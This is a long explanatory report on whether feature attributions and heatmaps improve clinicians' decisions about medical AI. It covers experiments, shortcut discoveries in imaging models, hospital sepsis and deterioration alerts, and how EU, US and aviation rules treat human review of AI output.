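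Adding the explanation to the AI's advice had no detectable influence on the doses. Compared with no advice, the plain advice moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the advice with the explanation moved it by 85. For the other drug, the shift was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors took an average of 79 seconds per patient with the plain advice and 83 with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

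Afterwards, senior doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at an average of 1.97 out of 5, and doctors in training rated it at 2.22. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor had followed the explained advice, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that researchers can rely on doctors' own reports to evaluate explanations. Some participants complained that the listed features made no physiological sense. The AI may have used those features for good reason, since it was trained on the records of 17,083 patients, or it may have learned a shortcut, and the doctors could not tell which from the list alone.

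A follow-up by Nagendran, Festor and Faisal (2024) tracked where physicians looked. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing psychiatric drugs in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations.

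SHAP can increase acceptance if someone translates it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians saw an AI's results alone, the results with SHAP, and the results with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

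A doctor who first chooses 4 units, sees the AI recommend 8 and settles on 6 has moved halfway to the AI's recommendation, which gives a weight of 0.5. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, the average score was 60.3 for results alone, 68.5 with SHAP, and 72.7 with both SHAP and the clinical explanation. Average agreement with the statement "I felt very confident using the system" rose in the same order, from 2.75 to 3.30 to 3.49 out of 5.

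More acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is correct, because a weight of 1 is the best possible response to correct advice and the worst possible response to wrong advice. The experiment shows that clinicians prefer explanations in their own terms and act on them more readily, but not that they became better at spotting bad advice.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, explained a model's insulin dose recommendations using an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with the system, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups felt more confident.

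The explanations in that study had to agree with medical knowledge as well as with the model. The software chose scores that minimised

error in reproducing the model's output + Σ λₖ × violation of medical rule *k*

where each λ sets how strictly the software enforces a rule. Three experts reviewed the explanations and helped to refine the rules until they found the results sensible. This removes nonsense caused by the attribution method, but it can also hide nonsense in the model. If the model really did raise the insulin dose for a bad reason, the penalty would push the explanation towards a better one. The explanation would become more plausible and less faithful in the case where the reviewer most needs a warning.

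In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation for a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. A review by Ud Din and colleagues reports that the clinicians preferred SHAP in 58 per cent of cases and followed the model 86 per cent of the time. The review gives the second figure in one passage for all the explanation formats, and in another for cases that the researchers knew the model had misclassified. Following an accurate model that often would be unremarkable, but it would be alarming if the figure covers only misclassified cases. Either way, ten clinicians are too few for a firm conclusion.

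### Experiments in which explanations helped

In some experiments, people were more accurate when they saw an explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and with explanations added. Their average accuracy, which gave equal weight to cancers and harmless lesions, was 79.9 per cent with the prediction alone and 82.7 per cent with the explanation. The difference was statistically significant. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

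This is probably the best evidence that an explanation can help specialists more than a prediction alone, but it has little bearing on Grad-CAM or SHAP. The earlier version of the system, described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explained its predictions in words and by marking regions of the image. A dermatologist can compare a statement such as "irregular border" with the lesion itself, the kind of check that Fok and Weld consider necessary for an explanation to improve decisions. With a heatmap, the dermatologist has to guess which feature of the marked area affected the prediction.

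*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports that explanations improved accuracy. However, the researchers showed participants only correct advice, and they acknowledge that the effect could have been different with wrong advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even a meaningless picture. The experiment shows that explanations can persuade people, which is useful when a doctor is sceptical of a good model.

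*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement among three radiologists who used Grad-CAM. They saw the heatmaps on a second reading, and no group saw the prediction alone, so the improvement could have come from the prediction, the second look at the scans or the heatmap. With only three readers, chance variation in one person's performance could also explain it.

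Less experienced people often gain the most from explained predictions. Junior clinicians did in the insulin-dose study, and Nagendran and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations made non-specialists more accurate at reading chest X-rays but did not help specialists. Less experienced people's performance can also suffer the most when the model is wrong, as it did for the lay people and medical students in the skin study. A hospital that gives explained predictions to junior doctors may therefore raise their average performance but make them more dependent on a model whose errors they cannot catch.

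### What 51 imaging studies add up to

The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers studies published up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Of the 51 studies, 37 used attributions. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 and SHAP in nine. For each outcome, the table shows how many of the studies that explicitly measured it found it better or worse with explanations.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No change | Worse |
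|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count of positive results for decisions overstates the evidence that explanations help. Ud Din and colleagues' definition of an effect on accuracy allows explained AI to be compared with either unexplained AI or no AI. They list the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as a positive result, although nearly all of that gain came from the prediction and the heatmap added no significant improvement. The 23 positive studies are therefore good evidence that AI can help clinicians, but much weaker evidence that explanations can. The last row is the most relevant to reviewers, but it contains only six studies, with no consistent result.

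Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and 33 studies had ten or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. These ratings add up to 52, one more than the number of studies. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, so the ratings partly reflect study size. That rule is reasonable, because two or three unusual clinicians can decide the result of such a small study.

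Of the 51 studies, 21 only asked clinicians for their opinions, which is easier than testing their decisions, or relied on a quick check by a few specialists. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), for example, 11 of the 12 cardiologists who read reports based on SHAP agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model. Nobody measured whether the cardiologists read heart traces more accurately. Interviewees in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) praised SHAP as a quick overview of a patient's risk, and most wanted it alongside other kinds of explanation.

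Participants in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) reported no significant improvement in trust, satisfaction or understanding when the model's output came with an explanation. Self-reported understanding can also be inaccurate. The review describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output.

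Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and concluded that heatmaps improve clinicians' perceptions of AI more reliably than their decisions. This fits the results of the larger experiments, including the one with 457 clinicians, which they do not cite. Because of that experiment, their statement that the field has no randomised controlled trials is too sweeping, although it used written cases rather than real patients. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust a model, and the reviewers found almost no evidence about patient outcomes.

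Artificial conditions limit even the better experiments. The physicians who judged skin photographs had no medical histories to consult and could not examine the patients. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers and students viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and were less accurate than the researchers had expected. In such conditions, people may rely on the AI more than they would at a hospital workstation. They may also be more alert to its errors than a tired doctor on shift, because they know they are being tested.

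The review suggests that explanations based on examples may work better than heatmaps because they make clinicians compare alternatives, but the evidence is still thin. The study it rates most highly found that people preferred altered images, which showed what would change the model's prediction, to heatmaps from LIME and another method. However, its 118 participants were not medical experts, and the advantage was in understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another study, 16 readers improved from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent when they saw similar cases. But similar images lowered accuracy on dog breeds in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, and in the skin study they misled lay people slightly more than Grad-CAM did when the model was wrong.

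## Reports from real models and hospital systems

Researchers have used attributions to find shortcuts that models had learned by accident. In the best-documented cases, they then confirmed the shortcut by editing images or changing the training data. Some hospitals use alerts that show staff the factors behind a patient's risk score. Studies of these alerts measure their overall effect, so they don't establish whether seeing the factors helped.

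### A tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a classifier based on an older technique, Fisher vectors, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the model step by step and divides it among the pixels. For some horse pictures, the neural network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's marked the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed until then.

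The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly reduced the older classifier's confidence and hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Nobody had to suspect the tag in advance, but someone did have to look at the heatmaps and realise that a tag has nothing to do with horses. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports an easier test, a search for this known fault in another neural network trained on the same collection. That network's heatmap for a horse picture also marked the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network had ignored it, so an audit of one model may not apply to another, even if both learned from the same pictures.

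Their neural network had a different shortcut, which they missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes of object. The network accepted only square images, so software had padded the borders of the others. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers found this with a program that groups large numbers of heatmaps by pattern. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. For the older classifier's horse pictures, the same program found four groups. One centred on horses and riders, another on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on the tag. A person still had to decide which of these were acceptable grounds for classifying a picture as "horse".

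Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people. After long training, its heatmaps no longer marked the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw that the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over the same switch. A real pinball machine would stop the game after a few nudges. The heatmaps drew attention to behavior that anyone watching the game could have seen.

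### X-rays that reveal their source

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai in New York. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. A program that ranked patients only by hospital would have reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

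The researchers made this study's heatmaps from a separate network that they had trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9 per cent of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps marked the metal token that technicians place in the corner to show which side is left or right. This is evidence that the token identifies the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Covering the token would probably not have removed the shortcut, because on average 36 of the 49 cells in the heatmap's grid were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95 per cent certainty.

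An experiment without heatmaps gave better evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how common pneumonia was at each one. They trained a network on each set and measured its AUC.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
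| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital strongly predicted the disease, the networks did better at the two hospitals and worse in Indiana. Zech and colleagues were testing whether such models work at other hospitals, so they were already looking for differences between sites, but they at first overlooked one within Mount Sinai. A network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand that the emergency department used another manufacturer's machines and stored its images with black and white reversed.

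In a more extreme case, many published COVID-19 models were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a fault for this reason before they drew any heatmaps. They trained networks the same way, using 408 positive X-rays, many of them from figures in scientific papers, and negative X-rays from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

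DeGrave and colleagues drew heatmaps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that show left and right, and also the edges of the image. To test whether the letters affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative X-ray's odds by more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds by more.

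They also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed the letters and altered the borders. This method does not use attribution scores, and its results supported the heatmaps.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanations of this kind, partly because testing at another hospital may miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, networks could still recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, and if more men than women have COVID-19 at both places, a network could use sex to predict COVID-19 at both. Their study is a good argument for using heatmaps to decide what to test, but they relied on the swaps and the outside data to establish that the shortcuts were real.

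Heatmaps are poorly suited to revealing shortcuts that affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. The networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but detected no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A model that relied on sharpness could well produce a heatmap centred on the lungs, because the lungs would be sharper too.

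### Sepsis alerts in San Diego

Nurses in two San Diego emergency departments began receiving alerts from the COMPOSER model in December 2022. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. If the risk is above a threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert that lists the top reasons for the estimate. The nurse can reply that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is already under way or that they will tell a doctor immediately.

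COMPOSER can also decline to give a prediction, labeling a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data is too unlike the data it learned from (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). A list of top reasons doesn't give this warning, because an attribution method can produce such a list even for a very unusual patient.

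*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the following 145 days. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3 to 9.5 per cent. A statistical model that adjusted for season, age, other illnesses and similar factors estimated that 11.4 per cent would have died without the alerts. The reported benefit is the difference between 11.4 and 9.5, or 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). More than half of that benefit depends on the estimate that the death rate would have risen without the alerts. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

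Even if the alerts did save lives, the study cannot show whether the list of reasons contributed, because the risk warning, the list, a button for messaging the doctor and extra training were all part of one programme. No group of nurses received the warning without the list. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor, which suggests that communication mattered, but nurses may have been more likely to notify doctors about patients who looked very ill. A hospital could test the list's effect by hiding it in a random half of the alerts.

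The study also doesn't show how often plausible reasons misled nurses. In earlier tests at the same sensitivity, only about one alert in five was correct, and Boussina and colleagues did not examine how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis. Nurses responded to over half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor. That may be sensible even when most alerts are false, because a message takes little time and untreated sepsis can kill.

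In August 2024, the hospitals added a language model that reads clinical notes when the diagnosis is uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), another before-and-after comparison, reports that staff then answered "no infection suspected" to 18 to 22 per cent of alerts, compared with 25 to 30 per cent before. The time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The abstract presents this drop in "no infection suspected" answers as a sign that the tool had become more useful, but staff might also have become more willing to accept wrong alerts. Alerts also rose from about 127 to 247 a month, so staff probably rejected more of them each month.

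### Commercial deterioration scores

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a patient will soon become critically ill. According to Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), doctors can add the score to their patient lists, and a report in each patient's chart also gives the contributing factors. A nurse interviewed by UNC Health (2022) found the score helpful for following a patient's condition and seeing why it might be getting worse. The factors can explain why the score rose, but the patient may be getting worse for a reason that the index doesn't measure.

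The Epic index is a form of logistic regression, so software can calculate each factor's contribution from the model's coefficients, without the approximations that a neural network would need. But the score can be inaccurate even when these contributions are correct. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand, predicted deterioration better than the Epic index. At the high-risk threshold, NEWS gave a median of eight hours' warning, compared with one hour for the Epic index.

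At Stanford, an Epic score of 65 triggered an alert for the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) compared patients whose highest scores were just below 65 with those just above it. These patients should be similar, which makes the design stronger than a before-and-after comparison. At the threshold, the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients who triggered the alert (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Deaths did not differ significantly. Gallo and colleagues stress that they tested the model, the alert and the meeting as a package. The checklist prompted staff to look for reasons for the patient's decline themselves, which may have helped more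 than anything on the screen.

A rival product, eCART, uses boosted trees and 97 variables, and did best in the comparison of six scores. The Polsky Center (2024) describes a display that shows a score and a risk level and links to instructions for assessing and managing the patient. In Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, the latest version had an AUC of 0.828 on 205,946 new admissions to 21 hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it based on accuracy results like these, which do not measure whether staff make better decisions. An earlier version was associated with a 29 per cent relative reduction in mortality, according to Veeva's *A rapid diagnostic of risk in hospitalized patients using machine learning*, but that figure, too, describes the effect of a whole programme.

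### What clinicians do with the reasons

There is little evidence about how clinicians use attributions at work. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. Few connected the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. Most ranked features for the model as a whole, which is of little use to a doctor assessing an individual patient.

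Many alerts do not change a patient's care, whether or not they give reasons. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of 362 sepsis alerts in which 30 per cent of nurses and 9 per cent of doctors and other prescribers said an alert had changed the patient's care. Some of the other alerts may have been false or come after staff had begun treatment.

Attributions failed to satisfy clinicians at one Norwegian hospital, even after long effort. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months with a team building software that would let clinicians use a finished model, which estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team included two specialists in explanation methods, and the project had developed several such methods for the model. A simple graph of the predictions persuaded the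 clinicians, who could compare it with their own assessment of the child.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. But the study covered only nine infants and three clinicians, and it measured trust rather than accuracy. To protect the infants, the team showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the graph could not have affected those decisions.

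### Auditing a model and approving a case

The shortcut discoveries show that attributions can help expose a real fault, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate, because a fault that heatmaps miss goes unreported unless another method finds it later. If Lapuschkin and colleagues had only inspected the heatmaps by eye, their neural network would have seemed free of shortcuts and the blue padding would have gone unreported. False alarms are probably missing from the literature too, since researchers have little reason to publish a suspicion that proved wrong.

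All of these discoveries came from audits, in which people examine a model over many cases. An auditor can compare heatmaps, edit images and test the model at another hospital. If a suspicion is wrong, the auditor has wasted some work. The San Diego team audited COMPOSER without relying on heatmaps. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* reports that they ran it on current patients for nine months without showing staff the results, and reviewed cases to learn when it went wrong.

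A reviewer approving one case sees one attribution and has to decide within minutes. If a fifth of a model's heatmaps highlight a tag, the reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of seeing it in that case, while an auditor checking ten random cases has an 89 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing the tag may not help the reviewer judge the case. In the horse pictures, the tag usually led to the right answer, so a reviewer who rejected every prediction based on it would mostly have rejected correct ones. An auditor who found it could have the model retrained before it was used on a picture of a car with the same tag.

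## What laws and regulators require of the human reviewer

Few AI laws require a named person to approve a model's output before anyone acts on it. More laws require that a competent person be able to understand and overrule the output. Some laws also require an explanation, but they hardly ever require anyone to show that it accurately reflects how the model produced the output.

### The European Union's AI Act

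The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, or if Annex III lists its use. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that Annex I covers most AI medical devices. Annex III includes hiring, facial recognition and the triage of emergency patients. The Act calls a system's developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, the "deployer".

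Having a doctor check the output does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons in draft guidelines that a human check does not change the system's purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively.

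The main rule on reviewers is in the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
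- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output
- stop the system safely

A heatmap or a SHAP chart could help with the third item, since Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account. But the article does not require providers to supply such a tool. Providers must also enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but they do not have to show that reviewers resist it.

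Article 14 does not require a reviewer to approve every output. Under this article alone, a hospital could let software sort X-rays automatically if staff could monitor, overrule and stop it.

The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 imposes the double check "in addition" to the ordinary oversight measures, which is good evidence that those measures do not already include sign-off.

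The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to tell the deployer the accuracy found in testing and any known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", and Article 13 sets no standard for when an explanation is good enough. The accuracy figure concerns the system's performance, so the provider of a pneumonia model could report its AUC and mention that it displays Grad-CAM heatmaps without reporting any test of the heatmaps. A regulator might still object to heatmaps that were known to mislead, because the instructions must be correct and deployers must be able to interpret the output.

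Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, hospitals must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who recognises a false alarm but is not allowed to override it would lack the necessary authority. Hospitals must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. This kind of monitoring is more like the audits that exposed shortcuts than like approving single cases. The article leaves hospitals free to organise the work and sets no minimum review time per case.

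The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only to Annex III systems, other than those for critical infrastructure, and only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. A patient who waited too long because of an emergency triage program might qualify, but a patient whose pneumonia was missed by a program that is high-risk only as a medical device would not. A SHAP chart alone would probably not satisfy Article 86, because it doesn't show what the staff did with the prediction. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc adds that the right matters only where EU data protection law doesn't already give the person a right to an explanation.

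### What applies in December 2026

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI medical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK medical devices developments* (2026).

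Many systems will be exempt even then. The Act will apply to operators of a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A single unit sold lawfully before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sold an X-ray program in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same version without meeting Article 14. The exemption may not last long for products whose developers often update the model. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030.

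The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before then.

Hospitals must already support AI literacy among staff who use these systems. In doing so, they must take account of their employees' knowledge and training, and of the patients on whom the systems will be used. Under the amended article, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

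Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to medical software. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly and each industry's own laws set equivalent rules. Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the Commission has proposed moving them to Section B too. The high-risk requirements would then apply to a device only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

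On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position, and the final law could differ. Even without the new law, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit Articles 13 and 14 in those cases.

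### The American test for decision-support software

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
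2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January.

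Models that analyse chest X-rays, CT scans or photographs of skin fail the first criterion, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap could not exempt them. In an example close to the boundary, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that drafts a summary and a recommendation from a radiologist's written findings, for the radiologist to revise. But if the software itself finds the abnormalities in the image, it remains a device under FDA oversight.

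Models that use patient records, for which developers often choose SHAP, can pass the first criterion. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while continuous readings from a glucose monitor count as a pattern. But the FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Earlier guidance treated urgency mainly as a reason to fail the third criterion, and the National Law Review reports that the 2026 version removed most of that language.

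In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software remains a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. A sepsis model such as COMPOSER looks only four hours ahead, so by this reasoning it would fail the fourth criterion, and listing the top reasons in its alerts would not change that.

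For slower decisions, the guidance leaves open whether a SHAP chart could satisfy the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information in the software or its labelling:

- the software's purpose, users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs and how to obtain them
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
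- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

A SHAP chart by itself does not cover the first three. It could contribute to the fourth, because the FDA thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by comparing the patient with a reference database. A SHAP score makes a similar comparison with a baseline. However, the FDA expects clinicians to understand the information independently, and few doctors could interpret a score in log-odds against a baseline that the screen does not identify. A SHAP chart alone would almost certainly not be enough, but one with a clear baseline could be part of an acceptable explanation. Developers may use other approaches that enable independent review, and some may need to test whether users can carry it out.

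The fourth criterion resembles Fok and Weld's condition that an explanation should let a person verify the answer. Neither the criterion nor the FDA's four recommendations include a test of whether the displayed reasons are faithful to the model. The agency wants developers to describe clinical studies, but these measure the performance of the algorithm or its recommendations, which can be good even when the reasons shown are wrong.

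Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA oversees it as a device and may require authorisation before sale. The exemption classifies software by its intended use, and does not require a doctor using exempt software to record that a review took place.

### Screening without a clinician's reading

The FDA can also authorise a device to produce a result that no clinician checks. In 2018 it did so for IDx-DR, which screens adults with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

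The evidence came from 900 patients at ten primary care sites. According to the FDA's announcement, the software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5 per cent of those without it. The agency relied on the software's measured accuracy at one narrow task, and clinicians did not need a heatmap because they did not have to judge the result. A patient with a positive result still goes to a specialist, who can catch a false positive. After a negative result, nobody has to look at the photographs, although at these rates the software misses about one in eight patients with more than mild retinopathy.

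### A law that requires a human decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

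California law also requires insurers to give the clinical reasons for a refusal in writing and to tell the treating provider which professional was responsible. They do not have to explain how the software reached its output. The insurer must periodically review the software's performance to improve accuracy and reliability, but the law sets no test for feature attributions.

California requires a person to make the decision to withhold care, whereas the IDx-DR result that sends a patient away for a year is the one no clinician has to check. One reason may be that insurers save money by refusing care, which gave lawmakers grounds to distrust automated refusals however accurate the software was. That does not show whether requiring a human decision prevents errors.

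### Levels of human authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in specifying how much authority a person keeps. Its 2024 guidance sets out three levels. At level 1, the AI assists a person by supplying information or supporting a decision. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI can carry out some decisions and actions under the person's direction or supervision. At level 3, the AI decides and acts largely by itself. The person can still override it at level 3A but not at level 3B.

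EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2. Under it, developers should design explanations that let the user judge whether a decision is appropriate, and choose when to show them based on how urgent the situation is. They should also ensure that the explanation for each relevant output is valid. This comes closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in the AI Act's articles on oversight, although EASA does not set a numerical threshold or prescribe a method such as SHAP. The guidance is not binding, and in late 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.

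Aircraft come under Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly. But the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the July amendment.

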